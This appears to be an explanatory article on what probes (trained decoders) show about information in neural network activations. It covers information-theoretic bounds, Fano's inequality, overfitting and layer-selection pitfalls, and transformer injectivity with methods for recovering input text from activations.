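# What a successful probe shows about usable information in a neural network

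## What is a probe, and why call it a decoder?

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some variable from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers train it on examples for which they already know the variable's value, without changing the network. For example, if a probe can predict from the numbers inside a language model whether a word is singular or plural, and it is nearly always right, then those numbers contain information about grammatical number, and the probe is one way to extract it. Probing is a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists syntax trees, factual associations and truthfulness among the things researchers have recovered with probes.

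A decoder is any procedure that takes an activation, meaning a set of these internal numbers, and returns a prediction about a variable. A probe is a decoder that got its parameters by training on labelled activations. The word is useful because it separates two objects that a phrase like "the network represents plurality" runs together: the activation, and the procedure that leads from the activation to the answer. Success belongs to the pair. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, builds this into his notation, where a probe's performance depends on the probe, the network, the data that trained the network, and the data that trained and tested the probe. Change any of them and the score can change. (Engineers also speak of "decoder-only" language models. That is the name of an architecture and has nothing to do with decoders in this sense.)

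The word "decoder" also specifies the direction of prediction, from activation to variable. An encoder predicts the activation from the variable. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) explains that a decoder shows whether a variable is predictable from the activation, ignoring everything else that makes activations vary, while an encoder shows how much of that variation the variable accounts for. A variable can be perfectly decodable even if it accounts for very little of the variation.

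### Activations and layers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer performs a calculation on a list of numbers and passes a new list on. The list at one layer for one input is a vector called the activation, written A.

A language model has one such vector at each layer for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model first looks up a starting vector for each token. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Each vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

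A typical layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron. The attention heads copy information from other tokens' vectors into the current token's vector (in models that generate text, only from earlier tokens). The multi-layer perceptron works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

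In "the keys to the cabinet", the vector at "cabinet" may carry information about "keys", because attention can move it there. Whatever a layer adds stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it, so probes at many depths often find the same variable.

### A probing experiment, step by step

Let the variable Y be whether a noun is plural. The experimenter needs sentences that already have grammatical labels. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, took theirs from Universal Dependencies, a collection of annotated text in many languages. The experimenter runs the language model on each sentence and saves the noun's label with the activation at the noun's position in one chosen layer. If the model splits the noun into several tokens, Li and Subramani use the last token. The result is a table with one row per noun, where each row contains the activation, perhaps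 a few thousand numbers, followed by a 1 for plural or a 0 for singular.

The network stays frozen while the probe is trained, meaning that none of the network's weights change. If training the probe also changed the network, a good score might only show that the training had put the variable there.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It has one weight for each coordinate of the activation, collected in a vector w, and a constant c. For an activation a it computes the weighted sum z = w·a + c and converts it into a probability:

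q(plural | a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a z of 2 gives about 0.88, and a z of −2 gives about 0.12. Fitting the probe means searching for the w and c that give the true labels high probability on average. The probe is called linear because its output depends on a weighted sum of the activations. It places a flat boundary in the space of activations, with "plural" on one side and "singular" on the other.

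The experimenter then scores the probe on held-out data, which are examples not used to fit it. A score on the training data is nearly useless. When activations have more coordinates than there are training examples, some weighted sum will almost always label the training set perfectly, even if the labels came from coin flips.

Published studies follow much the same procedure, with more care about the details. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. They saved the activation at the last token, because attention can bring information there from the whole text. Their main experiments used layer 20, where their ordinary probes did best. They trained on at most 1,024 examples per task, used validation data to choose settings such as the penalty on large weights,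 and only then used the test set, which held 1,945 examples on average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes logistic regressions with up to 2,000 training and 500 test examples per class. Its procedure also deletes any test text that appears in the training set, because a probe could get such a text right by memorising it.

Li and Subramani probed 19 models for inflection, such as number and tense. On English, linear probes reached an accuracy of roughly 0.9 to 1.0 at every depth. The probes used ridge regression, a close relative of logistic regression that fits the weighted sum to the 0s and 1s directly. On Turkish, accuracy was about 0.8 to 0.9. Most of the errors fell on rare categories, such as comparatives, superlatives and uncommon verb forms, so a high average can mask poor performance on the forms a linguist might care about.

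### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

A probe has the same accuracy whether it gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, lets us measure the difference in bits.

Entropy measures how uncertain Y is before anyone has looked at the activation:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits.

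Cross-entropy measures how badly the probe's probabilities fit the true values. For one example, the surprise is −log₂ q(y|a), where q(y|a) is the probability the probe gave the true value y. The cross-entropy is the average surprise over all examples, so lower is better. A probe that always gives the true value a probability of 0.8 scores about 0.32 bits. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the probe gives the true value a probability of only 0.01, the surprise for that example is about 6.6 bits.

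Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here H(Y|A) is the average entropy remaining in Y once the activation A is known. If Y is a fair coin flip and A is a copy that is wrong one time in ten, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The definition of cross-entropy includes the probe's probability q, but the definition of mutual information does not. Mutual information depends only on Y and A, with no limit on how A is processed. Usable information, by contrast, is how much the best decoder in a stated family reduces uncertainty about Y.

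### From brains to artificial networks

Neuroscientists were decoding brain activity long before anyone probed a language model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace a shift from studying single selective neurons to studying the information that many neurons carry jointly, citing work by Apostolos Georgopoulos in 1986 and James Haxby in 2001. Georgopoulos and his coauthors found that a weighted sum over many neurons in a monkey's motor cortex predicts the direction of its arm movement, although each neuron responds to a broad range of directions.

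In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong used a method very close to a modern linear probe. A brain scanner records activity in small blocks of tissue, each holding something like 40,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Researchers had assumed that each block would respond about equally to lines at every angle, but Kamitani and Tong found that some blocks responded slightly more to certain angles. By combining these weak signals with a linear classifier, they could tell which angle a person was looking at. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues recount the experiment in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016), but they doubt that a signal is information for the rest of the brain just because an experimenter can decode it.

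Belinkov dates perhaps the first such studies of artificial networks to 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and coauthors trained classifiers on word vectors. Several groups extended the idea to the inner layers of networks in 2016. One of them, Alain and Bengio (2016), called their classifiers "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and likened them to thermometers placed at many points at once. They put one after each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The probes' error on held-out images fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last.

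Some of that fall may come from the later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel of a layer to a single number. Deeper layers have more channels, so the probe after the first block had 256 inputs and the probe after the last had 2,048. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks that each have 1,024 channels, so the later layers were easier for a linear classifier to read even when the number of inputs stayed the same.

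### Present, extractable, used

Alain and Bengio describe probing as a way to ask whether "any information" about some factor is "present" in a part of the model. As they also state, their probes measured something different, which is how well a linear classifier can separate the classes. The literature has not always distinguished the two. Belinkov notes that researchers take a good score as a sign of "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining these terms precisely.

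- The variable is present if the activation determines it. Somebody who knew the activation, and had unlimited time and computing power, could work out Y. (When the activation only narrows Y down, mutual information measures by how much.)
- The variable is extractable if a given decoder can read it from the activation. This claim is incomplete until someone names the decoder.
- The variable is used if the network's own behaviour depends on it, so that altering the part of the activation that carries Y alters what the network does.

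Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information being present and being easy to extract. They print a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of an image file of the same lion. The bytes contain at least as much information as the photograph, but a person will recognize the lion much faster from the photograph.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) illustrates the gap between what a probe can extract and what a network uses. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires finding the opening bracket it matches. A linear probe could estimate the nesting depth, and on the harder versions of the task its estimates correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Deleting the directions in the activation that the probe relied on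 did not reduce the network's accuracy on long-distance pairs at all. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to its partner cut that accuracy by 0.967, nearly all of it. The deletion shows only that the network could do without those particular directions at that point. The researchers' further interventions, on the quantities that steer attention, indicated that depth does help to direct it.

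*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the decoder's role in a task with a larger vocabulary of answers. It reports that on trials where a language model picked the wrong answer, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. The model's own output at that depth is also close to a linear readout of the activation, so when the probe succeeded, its weights produced the right answer where the model's weights had produced the wrong one.

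A network may also depend on a variable that no linear probe can decode, because its later layers are mostly non-linear. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the variable is absent.

### A toy activation

For example, an activation might have two coordinates, A = (a, b). Each coordinate records an independent flip of a fair coin, with +1 for heads and −1 for tails, so the four possible activations each have probability 1/4. The two variables to decode are the value of a and whether a equals b.

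| Activation (a, b) | Value of a | Does a equal b? |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +1 | yes |
| (+1, −1) | +1 | no |
| (−1, +1) | −1 | no |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | yes |

Each variable on its own has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin flip. The activation determines both variables, so it contains the information about both, but we still have to check separately whether a linear probe can extract each one.

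## How much information does a probe's score prove?

A successful probe proves that the activation carries at least a certain amount of information about the variable. This minimum is the variable's entropy, H(Y), minus the probe's cross-entropy on held-out data. For example, if a label is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the probe's cross-entropy on held-out data is 0.30 bits, the activation carries at least 0.70 bits of information about the label.

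The proof is constructive, because the probe is a procedure that extracts the information. Suppose two people have the activations and the probe, but only one of them has the labels. She can send 1,000 labels in about 300 bits, instead of 1,000 bits, by using short codes for the labels to which the probe assigns high probability. The other 700 bits must have come from the activations, since the receiver has nothing else that varies from one example to the next.

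### Deriving the bound

Let p(y|a) be the true posterior, meaning the actual probability of y among all cases with activation a. Nobody knows p, but we can still write the probe's cross-entropy in terms of it. Multiplying and dividing by p inside the logarithm splits the average surprise into two parts:

cross-entropy = E[−log₂ q(Y|A)] = E[−log₂ p(Y|A)] + E[log₂ (p(Y|A) / q(Y|A))]

The first part is H(Y|A). The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true posterior and the probe's, averaged over activations. For a single activation it is

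KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y|a) log₂ (p(y|a) / q(y|a))

The KL divergence is never negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p, which is at most 0, and the KL divergence is that sum with its sign reversed (and in bits). So H(Y|A) can't exceed the cross-entropy, and

I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

The bound falls short of the true mutual information by exactly the average KL divergence between the true posterior and the probe's prediction. Suppose the true posterior for a balanced binary label always gives one value a probability of 0.9, and the probe picks the right value but assigns it 0.8. The probe's cross-entropy is 0.522 bits, while H(Y|A) is 0.469 bits. Its score therefore proves at least 0.478 bits of information, while the true amount is 0.531 bits.

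Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this derivation to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their variable was a word's part of speech, which in English had 16 possible values and an entropy of 3.61 bits. They trained 50 neural-network probes, kept the one with the best validation score, and measured its test cross-entropy as 0.23 bits. BERT's activations therefore carry at least 3.38 bits about part of speech, up to sampling error.

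The method also works for variables with several parts. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) uses probes to estimate how much uncertainty about a set of objects remains once the activation is known. One probe predicts the first object, the next predicts the second object given the first, and so on. The sum of their cross-entropies is an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty about the whole set.

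Comparing two scores is riskier than interpreting one. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, point out that a low cross-entropy can reflect either high mutual information or a low KL divergence. If the score improves from layer 5 to layer 10, layer 10 may carry more information, or the probe may fit it better. But a low KL divergence can't produce a good score by itself, because if the activation carried no information about Y, even a perfect probe would have a cross-entropy of H(Y), and the bound would be zero.

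Some other ways of estimating mutual information lack this protection. A common one sorts activations into bins and counts how often each label occurs in each bin. According to *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), such an estimate can be higher or lower than the true value. In one case, the estimate was higher for a small network than for a larger one that classified handwritten digits much more accurately.

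### What accuracy alone proves

Many publications report only accuracy. Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, converts an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. If e is the probability that the probe's guess Ŷ is wrong and Y has K possible values, then

H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

where H₂(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it in two steps. Somebody who has the guess first asks whether it is right, and the uncertainty about that is H₂(e). If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, there are K − 1 values left to choose from.

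The probe computes its guess from the activation, so the guess can't carry more information about Y than the activation does. For a balanced label with two values (K = 2), log₂(K − 1) is zero and the bound becomes I(Y;A) ≥ 1 − H₂(e), where e is the probe's error rate and H₂ is the binary entropy. If the probe is 90% accurate, the activation must carry at least 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about Y.

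| Accuracy on a balanced binary label | Information it proves |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |

If 95% of the examples belong to one class, an accuracy of 95% may prove nothing, because a "probe" that ignores the activation and always names the common class achieves it. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of zero on the information, since H(Y) and H₂(0.05) are both 0.286 bits. An accuracy of 96% would raise that bound to only 0.04 bits.

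A table of which labels the probe confuses with which can reveal information that such a result misses. Suppose the probe finds half of the rare cases and raises one false alarm for each case it finds. Its accuracy is still 95%, but its guesses carry about 0.07 bits of information per label, a quarter of the maximum possible. *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) credits the neuroscientist Alessandro Treves with first proposing a bound based on such a table, and warns that Fano's inequality may vastly underestimate the information.

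*Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks* (2019) measured how much information is lost by keeping only a network's best guess and discarding its probability. For a network that classified photographs as cats or dogs, the best guess was right 91% of the time and carried 0.570 bits about the species, while the probability carried an estimated 0.697 bits.

### Confident mistakes

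A probe can be accurate and still have a high cross-entropy. Suppose it is right 90% of the time but always gives its guess a probability of 99.99%. The loss is almost zero for each right guess but log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits, for each wrong one, so the average is about 1.33 bits. For a balanced binary label, the bound is then 1 − 1.33 = −0.33 bits.

Mutual information can't be negative, so this bound is true but useless. *ML-PWS* (2025), which estimates information between experimental time series, gives the general condition for a negative bound, which is that the KL divergence exceeds the true information. In our example, the same probe's accuracy is enough to prove 0.531 bits. Recalibrating the probe by replacing every 99.99% with 90% would lower the cross-entropy to 0.469 bits and raise the bound to 0.531 bits.

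Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, calculated how far accuracy and the cross-entropy bound on information can diverge. If a probe is 90% accurate on a balanced binary label and never gives the true value a probability below 0.0001, the cross-entropy bound can be anywhere from −1.23 to 0.90 bits. It is highest when the probe is certain of its right answers and nearly undecided on its wrong ones, and lowest when the reverse is true. Choi and colleagues consider such extremes unlikely in practice and found accuracy a fairly good proxy for information. Anyone with access to the probe's probabilities can calculate the bounds from both accuracy and cross-entropy and use the larger.

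### Scores on the training data

The bound holds only for fresh examples, which had no part in choosing q. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 shows how badly it can fail on the training data. Take p points in N dimensions, in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to sort the points into two classes. The number of ways that a flat boundary through the origin can separate perfectly is

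C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. The proof adds one point to p points that have a separable labelling. If some boundary that separates the p points passes through the new point, tilting it slightly can put the new point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p, N−1) of the old labellings yield two. Hence C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and applying this step repeatedly gives the formula.

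When p is no larger than N, the sum is 2^p, the number of possible labellings, so a linear probe can fit all of them. At p = 2N it can fit exactly half, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) also notes. With thousands of dimensions, the fraction falls sharply near p = 2N. Orhan's approximation still gives a separable fraction of practically 1 for 7,000 examples with 4,096 coordinates.

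A probe's constant c acts as an extra coordinate that always equals 1. The toy activation with its two coin flips therefore gives four points in three dimensions, and by the formula, 14 of the 16 possible labellings are separable. The two exceptions are "a equals b" and its opposite.

Once a boundary separates the training examples, making the probe's weights larger pushes the training cross-entropy towards zero. Someone who took that score at face value would wrongly conclude that the activations carry 1 bit of information about the labels, even if the labels were random. The activations that Kantamneni and colleagues probed had 3,584 coordinates, more than three times the number of training examples, so their separate test sets matter a great deal. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) also observe in *On the data requirements of probing* that probes reach almost perfect accuracy on their training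 data.

Real activations are somewhat harder to fit than Cover's points. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when the points are not in general position. For instance, many language models give two occurrences of the same word identical starting vectors, and no probe can label identical vectors differently. But non-linear probes can memorize more than linear ones. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes classifiers trained to predict random labels from a network's features. With ten possible labels, a classifier with a wide enough hidden layer recovered far more of the random labels than a linear one.

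### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one. If they choose it by its test score, that score is too high, because the choice depends partly on luck in the test set. Suppose 30 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 89 examples. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would typically score around 88%. Neighbouring layers actually make similar mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

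Using test data to choose which layer to probe can inflate the best score, by an amount that varies a great deal. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examined networks that process electrical recordings from the scalp. Choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer had seemed better than the output only because the researchers chose it on test data. In 11 others, the middle layer was still better when they chose it on validation data.

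The inflation was only 0.001 to 0.019 in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which compared 12 layers per model. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible bias, with differences of +0.005 and −0.026 for two models. However, its check varied the number of dimensions the probe used rather than the layer, so it provides little evidence about layer selection.

The remedy is to choose the layer without using the test labels. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses it by cross-validation on the training data, repeatedly fitting the probe on part of the data and scoring it on the rest. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeats the selection inside each of 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 splits, and layer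 29 was chosen in 13, so the exact number of the "best" layer probably doesn't mean much.

### Leakage between the splits

Leakage means that the test set contains something the probe could have memorized from the training set. Near copies can cause leakage just as exact copies can. For example, an experimenter might write sentences in pairs that differ by one word, and one sentence of a pair might end up in the training set and the other in the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* uses pair-aware cross-validation for this reason.

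Repeated words are a subtler problem. If "cats" appears in both the training and test sets, a probe for plurality can succeed on it by memorizing its label. The bound may still be valid for ordinary text, where words recur, but it does not show that the probe could label a noun absent from the training set. *Character Information in Language Models* tests whether probes generalize to new words by keeping all occurrences of a word in the same set.

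### Sampling error

Fano's inequality holds for a probe's true average accuracy over all examples, but a test set only estimates that average. An 80/20 split of the 444 programming tasks leaves 89 for testing. Suppose a probe gets 80 of those 89 right on a balanced yes-or-no label, an accuracy of 89.9%. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 82% to 95%. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.32 bits at the low end of that interval, 0.53 at the measured accuracy, and 0.70 at the high end, so we should claim roughly 0.32 bits.

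With an average of 1,945 test examples, as in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the interval around 90% accuracy narrows to 88.6% to 91.3%, or 0.49 to 0.57 bits. Both calculations assume that the examples are independent, but twenty sentences from one document may be equivalent to far fewer than twenty independent examples.

For cross-entropy, the standard error is the standard deviation of the surprises divided by the square root of their number. If the surprises average 0.30 bits with a standard deviation of 0.8, then 500 examples give an interval of about 0.23 to 0.37 bits, and the proven information is between 0.63 and 0.77 bits. This calculation can go wrong if the probe makes rare but extremely confident mistakes, because a small test set may contain none. Keeping every probability between 0.001 and 0.999 limits each surprise to about 10 bits. This changes the probe slightly, but the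 bound also applies to the changed probe.

### Why failure proves so little

A probe's score gives only a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations A and the label Y, so a bad score doesn't prove that the mutual information is low. For example, if a probe's cross-entropy on a balanced binary label is 1 bit, the true mutual information could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. The cross-entropy is H(Y|A) plus the KL divergence between the true posterior and the probe's predictions, and we can't tell how large each term is without knowing the true posterior.

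*Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks* gives the example of encrypted images. Without the key, they are indistinguishable from random noise in practice, so any practical classifier would score no better than chance. Yet the encrypted file may completely determine whether the picture shows a cat or a dog. The only rigorous and generally available upper limit on the information about the label is therefore H(Y), the label's entropy.

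Failures of this kind also occur with ordinary data. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, whose fixed word vectors don't depend on the sentence. On Turkish, the part-of-speech probe had a cross-entropy of 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. But the word can almost certainly be identified from BERT's activations, so they must carry at least as much information about part of speech as the word alone. The uncertainty about part of speech that remains given BERT's activations is therefore at most 0.23 bits, and the BERT probe missed at least 0.13 bits of available information (again, up to sampling error). Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the limited training data.

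Choi and colleagues found a similar shortfall in a speech model with 24 layers. They trained linear probes to identify which of 76 words a recording contained, and the information estimated from these probes peaked in the middle layers and then declined. When they instead retrained the model's remaining layers as the decoder, they recovered more information from the same activations. In the later layers, the linear probes had missed some of the information about the words.

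More training data helps a probe approach the best in its family, but it is hard to guarantee how close it has come. Zhu and colleagues calculate that with 65,536 examples and 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe's accuracy will be within 0.039 of the best possible linear probe's. They count 2^32 × 4,097 possible probes, but if each of the 4,097 weights can take 2^32 values, the correct number is 2^32 raised to the power 4,097. With that correction, the margin exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing about accuracy, and guaranteeing a margin of 0.05 takes about 73 million examples instead of the 40,000 they give. Real probes learn much faster than this worst case, so it is more useful to retrain on half the data and see whether the score is still rising. Even if it has levelled off, a different kind of probe might extract more.

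## If a network keeps everything in its input, what is left for a probe to discover?

A typical language model's activations carry as much information about a label as the input text does, because different texts almost never produce the same activation. We know this before training a probe, so a successful probe must show something other than the presence of this information.

### The data processing inequality

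Processing can't add information. If a network computes the activation A from the input X, then for any variable Y

I(Y;A) ≤ I(Y;X)

By the data processing inequality, I(A;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). For a deterministic network, where A = f(X), this follows from the bound on cross-entropy in the previous section. One way to predict Y from the input is to run the network and give each value y the probability p(y|f(x)), the true posterior given the activation. This procedure is a decoder of the input, and its cross-entropy is H(Y|A). No decoder of the input can have a cross-entropy below H(Y|X), so H(Y|A) ≥ H(Y|X). Subtracting each side from H(Y) gives the inequality.

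If the network is injective, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same activation, then the input X is a function of the activation A. The argument then also works in reverse, so the two quantities are equal.

The inequality also applies from one layer to the next, so a whole layer can't carry more information about Y than the layer before it. A single token's vector can gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens. In Alain and Bengio's image network, the later blocks were easier for a linear probe to read, but the full output of the first block carried at least as much information about the photograph's class as the full output of the last.

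### One activation per sentence

Pimentel and colleagues applied this reasoning to BERT. They assumed that BERT never gives the same vector to two different sentences, or to two positions in one sentence. An inverse function f⁻¹ then leads from the activations back to the sentence, and applying the inequality twice gives

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;A) ≥ I(Y;f⁻¹(A)) = I(Y;X)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. The activations therefore carry exactly as much information about part of speech, or any other label, as the sentence does. Under the same assumption, even a single token's vector identifies the whole sentence.

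Suppose we had a perfect probe for BERT's vectors and another for the word alone. The difference between their scores would be the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the word's part of speech. For instance, "love" can be a noun or a verb, and the sentence usually shows which. This difference is a fact about English, so any other network that kept everything in its input would give the same number. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe gives insight into language but none into the activations.

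They defend the assumption briefly, arguing that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences should be infinitely unlikely to share one. This shows that there are enough vectors for every sentence to have its own, but the assumption still needs a proof because a network may not assign them that way. A network whose weights were all zero would give every sentence the same vector. Transformers also contain operations that map different vectors to the same one, such as normalisation, which removes most differences in a vector's overall size.

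### The injectivity theorem

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer produces different vectors at the last token for any two different texts. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length, and initial weights drawn from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian. The result holds after any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Most models that generate text are decoder-only transformers, but BERT is not, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

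The proof has three steps.

1. **Collisions need special weights.** Fix two texts, and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token vectors when the network has weights θ. Every operation in the network is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Combinations of such operations are analytic too, and so is h. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. To rule out the first case, we need only one choice of weights that separates the two texts. If the texts differ at the last position, the weights can simply pass that token's starting vector through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy from the first position where they differ.

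2. **Random initial weights avoid collisions.** A draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in a set with no volume. The number of pairs of texts is enormous but finite, so all their collision sets together still have no volume.

3. **Training doesn't create collisions.** A gradient step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. This map is also analytic. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it expands or shrinks volume near each point, is zero only on a set with no volume. Elsewhere, the step can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after every step, and the probability of a collision stays at zero.

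The first step requires the activation functions, the non-linear functions inside each layer, to be analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all of them met this requirement. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

"Probability one" describes a random training run, and any particular network could be an exception. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, general web pages and collections of code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten texts with the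 closest vectors and tried every possible next token after each. For Gemma3-1B this gave about 343 billion pairs, none of which collided.

Such searches cover a tiny fraction of possible texts, and random sampling is a poor way to find the worst cases. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) constructed such cases by adding one more copy of a sequence's last token. They proved that the last-token vectors of the original and extended sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if information about position fades with distance. They also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last element of a long string of ones that ended in a zero. Once the string had about 300 elements, the model started to answer "one". The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected resembled these constructed cases. They were mostly pieces of Python code that differed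 only in the number of blank lines at the end.

### Recovering the text

Injectivity guarantees that the text can be worked out from the activations, but trying every possible text is infeasible, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the tokens one at a time, using the activations at every position in one layer. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the network on candidate tokens until one reproduces that activation. It then keeps that token and does the same for the second position, and so on. For 20 tokens this takes at most about a million trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to try likely candidates first.

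On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on the same kind of data. Their method adjusts an artificial token vector by gradient descent until the network's output at that position matches the target, then looks for a real token nearby. On ten-token prompts, a quick version recovered 35% of the prompts exactly, a more thorough one 66.9%, and the most thorough 97.5%. Most errors were on common function words, whose starting vectors have many close neighbours. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which they compared the methods, and was 27 to 47 times faster. GPT-2's activations were equally informative in every case, so the differences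 in success came from the search procedures and, to some extent, the samples of prompts.

All of these methods need the activations at every position. The theorem implies that the last vector alone is enough to recover the input, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that passes the last vector to a second language model, which writes out the text. This method recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token passages and a smaller share of longer ones.

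Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to reconstruct 512-token texts from the last vector of a small transformer. The decoders got 5.0% of the tokens right when the transformer had learned to predict the next token, and 4.7% when it was untrained. When a transformer of the same size had learned to reproduce its input, a newly trained decoder got 33.5% right. In exact arithmetic, all three vectors should determine the text, so the theorem can't explain the difference. Badger proposes calling a model invertible only if somebody can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computation, which he sets at about 24 hours on one H100 processor.

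### Rounding

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. With enough rounding, some collisions are certain. Llama-3.1-8B's activation has 4,096 coordinates, and if each is a 16-bit number, the activation has at most 2^65,536 possible values. There are more possible texts of 4,000 tokens than that, so some of them must share an activation. (Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, so this doesn't show that any two texts a person might write would collide.)

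In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested how coarse the rounding must be for texts to collide. He computed the activations of several Llama and Qwen models, then rounded them. No texts in his samples collided at 8 bits per coordinate, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. He used a simple rounding scheme in which one extreme coordinate makes the steps coarser for the whole layer, so a better scheme might cause fewer collisions.

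He also showed that rounding causes no collisions if δ < m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between any two activations. Rounding to multiples of δ moves each of the d coordinates by at most δ/2, so it moves the whole vector by at most √d × δ/2. Under this condition, that is less than m/2, so two vectors at least m apart stay distinct.

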